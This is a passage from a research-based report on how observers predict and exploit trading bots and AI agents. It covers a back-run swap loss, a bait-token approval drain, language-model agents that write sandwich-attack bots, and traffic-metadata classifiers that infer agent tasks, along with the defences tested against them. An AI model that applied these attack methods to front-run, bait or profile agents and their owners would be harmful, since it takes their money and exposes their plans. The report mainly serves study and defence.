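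The remaining route sent 17,957 ETH into a constant-product pool that, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, held 17.65 ETH and 331.63 AAVE. Under the pool's formula, a payment about a thousand times larger than its ETH balance buys nearly all of its AAVE and no more, whether or not a bot is watching.

The user's 1.21% slippage limit didn't help either, because it only capped how far the result could fall below the quote, and the quote was already ruinous. Aave's website warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user ticked a box to accept it. Aave has since begun blocking trades with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the protection off.

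The order of transactions in the block contradicts the reports of a sandwich. Rekt, which publishes anonymous authors, states that nobody had touched the pool before the user's trade and that the bot traded immediately afterwards, which makes it a back-run. The user's trade had left the pool full of ETH and almost out of AAVE, so anyone who sold it a little AAVE could take the ETH for a tiny fraction of its value. CoW Swap's account likewise mentions back-running and doesn't use the word "sandwich".

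The amount the user received fell short of the accepted quote by less than 2 AAVE (about $200), so interference after the quote can't explain a loss of $50 million. Even at the best quotes, the user would have lost about $45 million because the order was so large for such a thin market. Better routing could have saved at most the other $5–6 million, and perhaps none of it, since Rekt reports that the route behind the rejected quotes would have failed anyway.

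According to Rekt, the bot took 17,929 ETH out of the pool and paid 13,087 of it, or 73%, to Titan, the company that built the block. Estimates of the bot's profit range from $9.9 million to $12.5 million, depending partly on whether they include a second back-run in another pool. Titan's revenue from the incident was about $34 million. CoW Swap had sent the transaction privately but found signs that it leaked into the public mempool, which raises the question of whether those who see an action first can be trusted.

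### A bot that took the bait

Observers can be exploited too. On 20 June 2026, an attacker drained about $7.5 million from Jaredfromsubway by offering it trades that looked profitable. Analyses by two security companies, Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* and CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, agree on how the attack worked, though Blockaid's ends with an advertisement for its own products.

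To trade a token on Ethereum, a bot usually has to grant an *approval*, which allows another program to move up to a set amount of the bot's funds. An approval stays open until the other program uses it up or the bot withdraws it. The bot Jaredfromsubway granted approvals but never checked whether each trade had used them up.

The attacker created tokens with names such as "Wrapped Ether" and put them in pools whose prices suggested an easy profit. The first trades were real. According to CertiK, the bot made about 0.0024 ETH ($4) on its first one, which used up the approval as expected. Nearly a day later, the attacker switched the tokens to a mode in which the bot still got its profit but the approval stayed open. To time the switch, the attacker paid to have its own transaction run just before the bot's.

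Blockaid counted 423 approvals over 42 transactions, with the amounts growing to about 92 ETH each. The attacker then used the open approvals to take 1,475 ETH and $4.9 million in dollar-pegged tokens in a single transaction. By CertiK's block numbers, about 21 hours passed between the first bait and the theft.

Some reports put the loss at $15 million. Antipov links that figure to a post from an account in the bot's name. DigitalMoneyBox's *Ethereum’s Most Feared MEV Bot Loses $15M After Approving Its Own Exploit* reproduces the post, in which the account's owner asks whether people "seriously think $15 million is a big deal for me". The post is a boast and therefore weak evidence, so the safer minimum is $7.5 million, the total value of the tokens that the two companies traced.

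The attacker only needed to know that the bot would accept any trade that appeared to make money, and didn't have to break into the bot or steal its keys. Others can exploit a rule that simple even when they can't see the bot's next transaction, and an honest agent with predictable habits could have the same weakness. The threat of bait also affects observers, because a bot that stops to check each opportunity may lose it to a bot that doesn't.

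### What language models change for attackers

Neither analysis suggests that Jaredfromsubway used a language model, and a model would be too slow to choose its trades during live bidding. Ethereum blocks are twelve seconds apart, but Wu explains that builders accept bids until a fraction of a second before the deadline, so the winning bots respond to the latest prices within milliseconds. A request to a language model on a remote server takes several seconds.

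Language models can still write the bots. Wen and colleagues built EVAGE, a system in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 develop and repair trading bots before any trading begins. One agent coordinates three specialists, which work separately on the code that collects market data, the code that plans trades, and the code that tests them. The finished bot follows fixed rules, contains no language model, and typically plans a sandwich attack in a simple pool in 0.2 milliseconds.

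The system tests each bot on a private copy of the blockchain from a past moment. An agent must use the record of that test to prove that its bot makes money. If a test fails, the coordinating agent sends the error to the specialist responsible for that part of the code.

Wen and colleagues ran the bots on more than 1.5 million blocks from each of the blockchains Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, dating from February to August 2025. The agents first reproduced six strategies from published papers. They then produced five variants that, according to the paper, raised revenue by between 2% and nearly sixteenfold. They also adapted strategies to other kinds of exchange and to Base and BNB Smart Chain, though on Base they were limited to back-running. Wen and colleagues put the model fees at less than $60. The slowest adaptation to BNB Smart Chain took 2.4 hours.

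The five variants are less inventive than they look from the numbers, because each takes a known strategy and searches for a better trade size, using a method already in the code the agents were given. In one back-running example, the search raised the profit from 9.80 to 71.32 ETH. But one variant that supplies liquidity around several victims' trades earned 496 ETH in constant-product pools, against 761 ETH for the original, because the search stopped too early. On another type of exchange, a variant often pushed the price past the victim's slippage limit, which cancelled the victim's trade in 92.4% of the variant's failed attempts. Human experts also reviewed the code for the six reproduced strategies, although the paper describes the system as fully autonomous.

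These revenues are upper limits, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulation gives the bot unlimited capital and no competitors, and it leaves out payments to block builders, which took 73% of what the bot pulled from the pool in March. It also omits private channels, so some simulated victims may have sent trades that no observer could have read in time. Even under these conditions, the basic sandwich strategy made money on only 2.4% of the candidate trades in Ethereum's constant-product pools. EVAGE is good evidence that agents can write working bots cheaply, but not that those bots would beat experienced operators.

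Wu looked for signs that bot developers already rely on language models. He compiled a list of 5,868 outages at AI and computing services in 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum. If bots consult an AI service for each trade, their trading should drop when the service fails. If developers instead use AI to write the bots, trading should continue but new bots should appear more slowly.

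The results mostly fit the second pattern. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading contract fell to 0.67 of its usual level, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.92. It was still 0.66 two days later. Three days after the outage it rose to 1.23, possibly because developers were catching up, but the interval for that day includes no change. The same operators' releases of all kinds of contract, most of which had nothing to do with trading, stayed close to normal at 0.94. Over the four days, the estimated shortfall in new trading contracts was about 15%, with an interval from almost nothing to 31%.

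Bots already in operation kept trading during the outages. In the main comparison, sandwich attacks and price-gap trades stayed within a few percent of their usual rates, but forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which bots also carry out for profit, fell to about a quarter of their usual rate. Wu couldn't explain the drop. It didn't consistently begin and end with the outages, and such sales come in bursts when prices fall, so chance may have played a part.

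The blockchain doesn't record who uses which coding tool, so the link between AI services and new bots is an inference from timing. Evidence from Base is mixed. Operators there created fewer contracts of all kinds during OpenAI outages, but the hourly number of new trading contracts didn't change when Wu looked at outages across all AI companies. His estimates also combine several types of bot, so they don't show how much sandwich attackers depend on AI. A bot that ran a small language model on its operator's computer would keep trading during an OpenAI outage, so the study can't completely rule out that bots use models in live trading.

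## Reading an agent's next step from its network traffic

Sandwich bots can read a pending trade in full because the mempool is public. Most AI agents instead send encrypted messages over the internet to other agents, online tools and the companies that run their language models. Encryption hides the content of these messages but not their *metadata*: who contacts whom, when, how often and with how much data. An observer that knows an agent's routines can sometimes infer from the metadata what the agent will do before it sends the decisive request. The evidence for this comes from laboratory recordings of language-model agents and from one closed test, and none of it comes from an attack on a working market.

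### What encryption leaves visible

An agent calls tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and hands work to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A). *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, explains that an agent's host controls its tools but can't see inside another party's agent. Messages in both protocols normally travel over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, but anyone on the path between the two machines can still see their addresses and each message's time, direction and approximate length.

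Chat assistants stream their answers a few letters at a time, so the lengths of the encrypted pieces alone can reveal a good deal about an answer. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, earlier researchers used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

*A2A-MetaTrace* (Dangol, 2026) provides recordings of what an observer sees when agents talk to one another. In the first, a client seeking a currency quote sends 92 bytes to a registry, a directory of agents, and gets 425 bytes back. It then sends a 355-byte request to one of the agents, which starts to reply about 1.4 seconds later with a long run of 140- to 150-byte messages. An observer that has seen this sequence before, labelled as a currency request, may recognise it the next time, even though nothing in it refers to currency.

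The addresses can reveal more than the sizes. An A2A agent advertises its skills in an Agent Card, which it posts at a standard web address, so an observer can often look up what the agent at a given address does. Tasks also tend to follow a routine, so an observer can sometimes predict a later contact from the first ones. For example, an observer who saw the agent get quotes for packing boxes and a parking permit could predict that it would later ask for a van. The exposure window then opens before the agent makes that request.

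Far fewer parties can watch this traffic than can read a mempool. The observer has to be on the network path, like an internet provider, an office network or a cloud company, so a reseller in another town normally could not see it. A cloud company that hosts many agents can see the traffic of all of them at once. Some parties see more than the metadata. The registry receives the name of the skill the client is looking for. A company that runs an MCP tool receives the tool's name and the details of each call, and *IntentMiner* (2025) describes how the company could infer the user's purpose from these without seeing the original request. The risk therefore depends partly on whether an agent's owner can trust these intermediaries.

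### How accurately an observer can recognise a task

Dangol made the recordings with sample agents from the A2A project. Each agent ran on its own server and made real calls to language models from OpenAI and Google. The recordings cover nine types of task in three versions each, for a total of 270 tasks and 101,516 messages. The observer only watches the traffic. It trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on the metadata of some tasks and uses it to identify the type of others.

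The classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 37% after the first 30% of a task and reached 67% by the 40% mark, so an observer would have more than half of the task left in which to act. Accuracy hardly changed when Dangol merged each agent's streamed reply into a single observation, which cut the average number of messages per task from 376 to 11. The result therefore doesn't depend on the long runs of short messages, which a real network would partly merge.

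However, the classifier only recognises routines it has seen and can't work out the purpose of an unfamiliar one. It could tell all 27 versions apart as well as it could tell the nine types apart, which suggests that it identified the version and inferred the type from that. When Dangol left one version out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy fell to 18%, close to guessing, and for seven of the nine types the classifier never gave the right answer. An observer using this method could easily read an agent that runs the same purchasing procedure every morning, but would have difficulty with one that plans each job afresh.

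Agent traffic is not unusually revealing either. Dangol ran the same analysis on traffic between the internal programs of a large computing cluster and identified the service 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the type of agent task. But a company's internal traffic stays within the company, while agents deal with strangers, some of whom may profit from acting first.

An independent team, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), reported higher figures in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded teams of two to five language-model agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, coding and contract analysis. Their observer saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, not the agents' messages to one another. It identified the kind of task 85% of the time when the agents all talked directly to each other and 86%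 when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives a best figure of 90.7%, from fewer recordings.) With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% and 78%, respectively. But when a classifier was trained on one team structure and tested on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested their classifier on tasks absent from its training, and it did well, which seems to contradict Dangol's result. The likely explanation is that the two experiments withheld different things from training. Pouryousef and colleagues withheld individual tasks, but their tasks of the same kind mostly come from one existing test set and probably resemble one another in format and length. The most informative feature was the amount of data the agents sent to the model, so the classifier may have succeeded largely by recognising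 how long a contract or a debate question usually is. Dangol withheld a whole sequence of agents. The two results suggest that an observer can recognise a new case of a familiar procedure but not a new procedure.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examine traffic between users and agents and explain why tool use leaves a recognisable trace. An agent that searches the web produces one burst of traffic for the search and another for the summary. One that makes an image sends a short text, pauses, and then transfers a large file. Using such patterns, the researchers' classifier identified which of 50 agents a person was using 86.7% of the time, and which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing 94.1% of the time. It remained fairly reliable when the traffic included agents it had never seen, which is a more realistic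 condition because an observer can't expect to know every agent on a network.

The sites an agent visits can reveal what it is working on, even to an observer who doesn't know how much data is sent. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to research a question. Using only the sites' addresses and the times of the visits, they recovered more than 73% of the purpose and subject matter of the user's request, by their own measure. This kind of leak could expose an investment fund's plans if its agent researches a company before buying its shares.

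All these experiments are easier than real surveillance. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic from a single server, without the irregular delays of the internet. They also assumed that the observer knows where each task begins and ends and that every task belongs to one of the ten kinds. Dangol's observer also receives traffic already divided into tasks. On a busy network, an observer would first have to separate the traffic of many tasks running at once.

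### What a prediction is worth to the observer

An observer that wants to profit doesn't need to identify every task. It needs to find enough of the valuable ones while it can still act. Dangol measures this with the *capture ratio*. Suppose the observer wants tasks of one type and can interfere with exactly as many tasks as there are of that type. Its precision is the share of its chosen targets that really are of that type, and the base rate is the share it would get by choosing at random. The capture ratio is then

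(precision − base rate) / (1 − base rate).

It equals 0 if the observer does no better than chance and 1 if it never picks a wrong target.

The recordings contain 30 tasks of each type, and each type makes up 1/9 of the total, a base rate of 0.111. An observer that wants one type and can interfere 30 times would therefore hit three or four of them by picking at random. If 20 of its 30 picks are right, its precision is 0.667 and its capture ratio is (0.667 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111) = 0.63. Dangol reports this ratio as the average for an observer that has seen whole tasks. An observer that had to choose after the first fifth of each task achieved 0.41, or about 14 correct picks out of 30.

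The capture ratio can be low even when the classifier is usually right. For example, a classifier might always recognise six of the nine types but be unable to tell the other three apart. It would be right about a third of the tasks of those three types, so its overall accuracy would be 78%, better than Dangol's. But if the observer wanted one of those three types, its 30 picks would be spread over 90 tasks that looked the same to it, and only about 10 would be right. The capture ratio would be (0.333 − 0.111) / 0.889 = 0.25. Something similar happened in Dangol's simulations with eight types of task. With two defences in place, the classifier still named the type correctly 42% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, but an observer choosing its targets after the first fifth of each task had a capture ratio of only 0.12. A defence can therefore prevent most of the exploitation even if it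 fails to protect privacy.

Knowing a task's type helps an observer only if the type determines the task's value. In other simulations, the capture ratio was 0.86 when a task's value depended entirely on its type and 0.01 when the two were unrelated. The van reseller made £60 because the mover had to be out by Saturday night. An observer that knew only that somebody was about to book a van couldn't distinguish her from a customer with a week to spare, and would sometimes be left with a van that no one wanted. Several observers with the same information would compete for the same targets, so each would get a smaller share, although their victims would lose just as much.

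### A race in a closed test

Dangol then tested whether an observer could use a prediction in real time to beat a victim agent to a scarce resource. The victim repeatedly carried out a two-step task over real A2A software. It first exchanged messages with a worker agent, whose replies had a different pattern of sizes and timing for each hidden type of task. It then asked another agent for a resource, which that agent gave to whoever asked first. The observer watched the start of the first step, predicted which resource the victim would request, and tried to claim it first.

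The test consisted of three contests with 100 rounds under each condition. The table shows how many high-value rounds the observer won. In the "padded traffic" condition, the victim's first exchange used messages of constant size, sent at regular intervals.

| Contest | What the observer had to predict | Ordinary HTTPS | Padded traffic | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race | Whether the task was worth attacking | 100% | 53% | 50% |
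| Discovery poisoning | Which capability the victim would seek | 100% | 26% | 25% |
| Bid pre-emption | Which item the victim would bid for | 100% | 18% | 17% |

With so few rounds, the small differences between the last two columns could easily be due to chance. Padding kept the observer from knowing what to race for. The observer still raced, and padding didn't slow it down or block its request.

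The perfect scores under HTTPS are weaker evidence than they seem. Dangol designed the worker agent so that its replies would differ by type, and created the scarce resource for the test. On the recordings of the A2A project's agents, the same kind of observer was right only two times in three. The race shows that an observer with a good prediction can act on it before the victim finishes, since both sides ran in real time over working software. It doesn't establish how often a real market would have both a routine that can be read from traffic and a resource that goes to whoever asks first. One researcher developed both the attack and the defences against it, and has published them as a preprint with the recordings.

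### Disguising the traffic

Several kinds of metadata can reveal an agent's task, so hiding only one does little to conceal it. Dangol tested them separately in an experiment with six types of task, using message sizes and times measured over real A2A connections. A classifier identified every task correctly from the addresses alone. Its accuracy was 84% from timing alone, 68% from the volume of data alone, and 45% from only the number and order of messages, compared with 17% for guessing. Removing any one kind of metadata from the full set lowered its accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.

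An agent has three main defences. It can use a fresh identifier for each interaction, so that an observer can't link its messages by address. It can split its messages into pieces of equal size and send them at fixed intervals, which hides their length and timing. It can also add dummy messages, called cover traffic, so that every task looks like the same steady stream.

Dangol compared the first two defences with two existing anonymity networks, Tor and Nym. Tor passes a connection through a chain of relays so that no single relay has the addresses of both ends. Nym is a mixnet, whose relays also delay messages and mix them with other people's. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the task and how long each task took.

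| Connection | Recognised | Recognised with fresh identifiers | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTTPS | 99% | 92% | 0.26 s |
| Tor | 98% | 65% | 5.89 s |
| Nym | 97% | 73% | 8.26 s |
| Constant size and rhythm | 100% | 32% | 1.62 s |

Tor and Nym added more delay and gave less protection because they hide who is talking to whom, while this observer is trying to infer what kind of task is under way. Tor keeps the timing, size and direction of each message, and Nym disturbs the timing but leaves the sizes and number of messages recognisable. Dangol also placed the observer right next to the agent's own software, and an observer further along the route might learn less.

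Making messages the same size and sending them at regular intervals did nothing on its own, because the addresses still identified the task. Combining this with fresh identifiers cut recognition to 32% but used about five times as much data. The added delay of about a second per task would hardly matter to someone hiring a van, but it would ruin a trading bot. The remaining recognition comes from the number of messages, which still varies with the task. Dangol also let the observer retrain its classifier on the disguised traffic, which raised its accuracy only to 36%.

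Combining cover traffic with fresh identifiers was the only measure that reduced the retrained observer to guessing, and it required sixteen times the original amount of data. Measures that used less data barely worked. Rounding message sizes up to a few standard lengths increased the data by half and left recognition at 99%, and occasional bursts of dummy messages left it at 98%.

An alternative is Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard under which a relay hides the client's address from the server. Used alone, it left recognition at 65%. Adding padding, cover traffic and fresh identifiers lowered recognition to 30%, but took thirteen times the data and eleven times the delay. Dangol attributes the remaining recognition to timing differences of less than a millisecond that arose because all the programs ran on one machine. When the classifier ignored timing, it did no better than chance.

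Dangol calculated that fresh identifiers and padding together would reduce both recognition and the capture ratio to the level of guessing on the 270 recorded tasks. The calculation used the existing recordings rather than new, protected traffic. Other studies support the claim that partial measures are not enough. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about message size from their data, as perfect padding would, and their classifier still identified the kind of task 54% to 59% of the time. When Jeong and colleagues limited the range of sites that a research agent visits or disguised its trail, their attack's success fell by an average of 29%.

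Fresh identifiers also conflict with how A2A agents prove who they are, which usually relies on a lasting identity such as a certificate or an account. An agent that changes its identifier for every job would need another way to prove it may make a request, such as a signed credential that confirms its rights without naming it.

An agent's owner can't solve the problem alone, because both ends of a connection have to support the disguise. Dangol modelled what happens as the agents that provide services gradually adopt fresh identifiers and padding. When a quarter of them had adopted both, recognition didn't fall, since a partly disguised task is also a distinctive pattern. Recognition was still 91% when half had adopted both, and 79% when three quarters had. It fell to about 38% only when every provider took part.

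## Predicting an agent from its habits and from what it says

An observer may predict an agent's next action without seeing the pending action or any network traffic. It can study the agent's past actions, which public blockchains record permanently, or what the agent says when it negotiates. Both methods can work before the agent submits an action, so the exposure window opens earlier than in a mempool. The evidence on habits comes mostly from simulated traders and laboratory games played by language models, and the evidence on talk comes from simulated negotiations and one set of laboratory trials. None of it shows an observer profiting from a language-model agent in a real market.

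### Learning a trading rule from past trades

Suppose a fixed-rule bot compares the price of ETH on two exchanges once a minute and trades whenever the gap exceeds 0.05%. Its owner never publishes the rule, but the ledger shows when the bot traded, and anyone can look up the prices at those moments. An observer notices that every trade falls on the minute. If the bot traded at a gap of 0.052% but not at 0.048%, the threshold must lie between the two. The observer can then watch the same prices and predict when the bot will trade next.

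The size of the trade may be just as easy to work out. Ye and colleagues derive the best amount to spend for a cautious agent that buys a token on one blockchain and sells it on another:

*x* = *p*(*μ* − *p*) / (*λσ*²)

Here *p* is the price on the first chain, *μ* and *σ*² are the expected value and variance of the price on the second chain, and *λ* is the agent's aversion to risk, which its developer sets. An observer can estimate everything except *λ* from public prices. If its estimates match the agent's, the observer can work out *λ* from a single past trade and then calculate the size of the next one.

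Ye and colleagues tested how well an observer could predict such an agent. Their trader was a simulated fixed-rule program, not a language model, and traded about once every ten periods. They added random noise to the timing, size and route of its trades, from none at protection level 0 to the maximum at level 1. The observer saw the last 20 trades and predicted the next trade's timing and route between blockchains, using simple rules based on the median and the most common choice. The table shows how often the observer was right over 30 trials at each level.

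| Protection level | Timing | Route | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 31.6% | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The perfect score at level 0 only confirms that a trader is easy to predict when it repeats itself exactly. The more useful result is that the route stays predictable for longer than the timing, because the agent keeps returning to its preferred routes.

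Ye and colleagues conclude that moderate randomisation, at levels of about 0.4 to 0.6, cuts exposure to MEV "by over 50%" with only a modest loss of profit. Their table supports this for most of that range but not for the bottom. Correct predictions of both timing and route fell by 70.7% at level 0.6 but by only 45.8% at 0.4. The simulated observer also never traded on its predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much money the randomisation would save.

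The "modest" loss of profit comes from a formula rather than from trades. Noise makes the agent trade at worse moments and in worse amounts. For trade size, the cost grows with the variance of the noise, so small deviations cost very little, but doubling the typical deviation quadruples the cost. The formula for the agent's overall result simplifies to

*U*(*φ*) = *U*₀ + *φ*(*S*(*φ*) − *L*(*φ*)),

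where *φ* is the protection level, *U*₀ is the result without noise, *S* is the saving from avoided attacks and *L* is the loss that the noise causes. Noise therefore pays only while *S* is larger than *L*. If few observers are watching, there is little to save, and the agent may do better by trading predictably.

Adding noise to its choices protects an agent only from prediction. Once the agent's transaction is in a public mempool, a sandwich bot can read the exact size and slippage limit, even if the agent chose them randomly.

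### Transfers that reveal the next trade

Even an agent without habits can reveal its next step by moving money between blockchains, because the transfer is visible before the funds arrive. Ye and colleagues cite average delays of 242 seconds when a trader sends funds across and 9 seconds when it holds funds on both chains, based on measurements of 242,535 trades worth $868.64 million on nine blockchains. Randomising the moment of the transfer doesn't help, because the observer responds to the transfer itself. Holding funds on both chains helps, but it ties up money the agent could use elsewhere.

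The observer still has to guess what the funds are for. Someone who sends USDC to another chain might want to buy ETH, lend the money or leave it there. If the observer guesses wrong, it has paid for a token it didn't want. The guess is much safer if the agent has made the same transfer many times and always followed it with the same trade.

Agents that trade on price gaps between blockchains have thin margins, so a little interference can erase their profit. Ye and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of it. On a $50,000 trade, that gap is worth $22, minus $5.25 in fees. If an observer sold just before the agent on the chain where the agent planned to sell, and pushed the price down by a little over 0.03%, the agent would make nothing.

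Ye and colleagues cite *The Walls Have Ears* (2025), in which Li and others found cross-chain sandwich attacks worth $5.27 million in two months. That is about $2.6 million a month, more than the roughly $1.4 million that traders lost to ordinary sandwich attacks on Ethereum in thirty days of early 2026, according to the corrected dashboard figures. The periods and methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Ye and colleagues don't say whether any of the victims were AI agents.

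### Whether language models can randomise

In theory, an agent can protect itself by mixing its actions at random, but only if it can produce the mixture. A fixed-rule bot can call a random-number generator. A language model draws each piece of its text at random from a range of likely continuations, so, as Alqithami points out, its output varies between runs even when the input is identical. In experiments, though, its choices of action often don't vary.

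Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent 100 separate requests at each probability. When they asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, had almost no effect on the one model they tested. They also gave five models a practical problem that called for a 40/60 split, and all five worked out the correct split but didn't follow it.

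Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found the same weakness in six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though not in their makers' most capable models. He asked them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, four of the six always chose the likelier letter. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions; correct randomising would have produced about 166.

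Showing the models a record of their earlier choices improved their averages but made their sequences easier to predict. Five of the six models came close to a target of 50%, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an observer that had seen one choice could usually predict the next.

A random-number tool largely solved the problem. When the models could request a number between 0 and 1, they almost always did, and they used it correctly. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points, about the error that chance alone would produce with so few decisions.

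However, the models did not always use the tool when they had to find the right mixture themselves. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies in which the model chooses "Top" or "Bottom" and wins more by matching its opponent. He raised the model's prize for matching on Top to four or eight times the base amount. In equilibrium the model should still choose Top half the time, because the opponent's prizes haven't changed and that mixture still leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. When the prize was eight times the base amount, the models without the tool chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of cases. In the replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium correctly but then picked one action, writing in one reply, "But since I have to pick one".

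When the tool was available, Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions with even prizes but only 7% with uneven ones. Foster then calculated how much an opponent could gain from the models' remaining habits. For each prompt, he chose the opponent's best action using one half of the model's answers and tested it on the other half. For the commercial models, the first half contained only five answers. The table shows the opponent's average gain over its equilibrium payoff.

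| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. The prizes were hypothetical and the opponent was a calculation, so these figures show how much an observer could gain in principle. As a simple precaution, an agent's owner can work out the right mixture in advance, state it in the instructions and supply a random-number tool. The figures suggest that even these models can then follow the mixture closely.

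*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, a 2025 study, distinguishes deciding to randomise from being able to do it. It found that weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt said, while stronger ones randomised more when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited the opponents' patterns. A language model can therefore exploit other agents as well as be exploited by them, at least in a game slow enough for it to keep up.

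Training may make models' choices less random. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models choose more randomly before developers train them to follow instructions and preferences. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer is the cause, but they didn't test this.

### Predicting an agent from another copy of its model

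If a model nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation, an observer can learn about one agent by questioning another that runs on the same model. Foster measured how often two copies of a model agree when given the same prompt. Without the random-number tool, copies playing the matching role agreed 90% to 100% of the time, except Gemini's, which agreed 57% of the time in one version of the game. Proper randomising would give 50%. In the opposing role, agreement ranged from 50% to 100%. With the tool, agreement in the matching role fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but Gemma 4's copies still agreed at least 93% of the time when the prizes were uneven.

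How much the observer needs to know about the prompt depends on how much the prizes differ. When the prizes were equal, the models almost always picked whichever action was listed first, so an observer that didn't know the order could only guess. When one action had a large prize, nearly all of them chose it regardless of order, so knowing the prizes was enough. A real agent also has private instructions, a memory and a wallet balance, and an observer that rents the same model doesn't have access to these. Foster leaves open whether the habits he found persist in such settings.

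*The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies trading algorithms that many investors share. Outsiders who can run or freely query a copy of such an algorithm can predict its trades without understanding how it works. If the algorithm randomises its trades, they learn only the probabilities. The paper also proves that tighter defences may not protect the algorithm, because an observer can threaten to make its trades fail until it accepts some exploitation. For example, the observer could repeatedly push the price past the algorithm's slippage limit.

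Fábrega and colleagues tested this by simulating an algorithm that predicted prices correctly, using trading data from June 2024 to July 2025 on the exchange Uniswap. Even moderate defences against exploitation substantially reduced the algorithm's profits. But all seven AI-run investment projects in their survey keep their algorithms private, so outsiders can't run a copy. Secrecy also lets insiders who know an algorithm exploit the project's investors.

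### What an agent reveals when it negotiates

A negotiating agent can leak its owner's limits as well as its next action. These limits might include the most the owner would pay, the latest date they could accept, or the best offer they have from someone else. The reseller in the van example profited because it learned of a booking and booked the van first. Knowing that the woman would pay up to £220 would have been useless to it without the van. The rental company could use that figure without having to act first, by quoting her £215 instead of £140.

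An observer can exploit a leaked action only until it takes effect, but can use a leaked limit, meaning the worst terms an agent will accept, until the agent's circumstances change. A transaction in a public mempool reveals both the trade and its slippage limit.

*MAGPIE* (2025) tests whether language-model agents reveal private facts in simulated negotiations. In one condition, the agents received a profile with public and private information but had to judge from context which facts were sensitive. GPT-5 graded the transcripts and found that GPT-4 disclosed 11.0% of the private items in full and 48.8% in part, counting harmful hints as partial disclosures. The rates may differ for newer models, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, and for agents that are told what to keep secret. They also don't measure financial harm, because a leaked fact costs its owner money only if the other side uses it.

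*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes an example of an agent using what it inferred. The agent is a language-model seller trained with rewards for good deals. In a sample transcript, it faced three buyers with hidden budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. All three had to open with a bid of about 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller couldn't infer their budgets from the first bids. Two buyers then stopped raising their bids and the third continued. The seller sent its remaining messages to the third buyer, which had the largest budget, and sold to it. In a separate example, an untrained seller settled early with a poorer buyer at close to cost. Two transcripts aren't enough to establish how often the method works.

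A seller can infer a buyer's budget from the bids of the buyer's agent, even if the agent has been told to keep the budget secret. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent can spend up to $3,000 on health insurance. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking increases suggest a limit near $3,000, even though the agent never mentions one.

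Rani measured this leak in 3,000 simulated negotiations between fixed-rule programs, not language models. Each buyer followed the rule

*o*ₜ = *o*₁ + (*θ* − *o*₁)(*t*/*T*)^*α*,

where *o*ₜ is the offer in round *t*, *o*₁ is the starting offer, *θ* is the budget, *T* is the number of rounds and *α* controls how quickly the buyer gives ground. Budgets ranged from $2,000 to $8,000. Three kinds of classifier estimated the budget to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases, against about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range. The rule makes this easy, because a buyer that reaches the last round offers its entire budget.

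Adding random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, cut the classifiers' accuracy to between 32.5% and 40.2%. It also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long. The classifiers had trained on offers without noise, which favours the defence. When Rani adapted one to the noisy offers, its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.1%. But another classifier reached 40.2% without this adaptation, so a stronger observer could probably do better.

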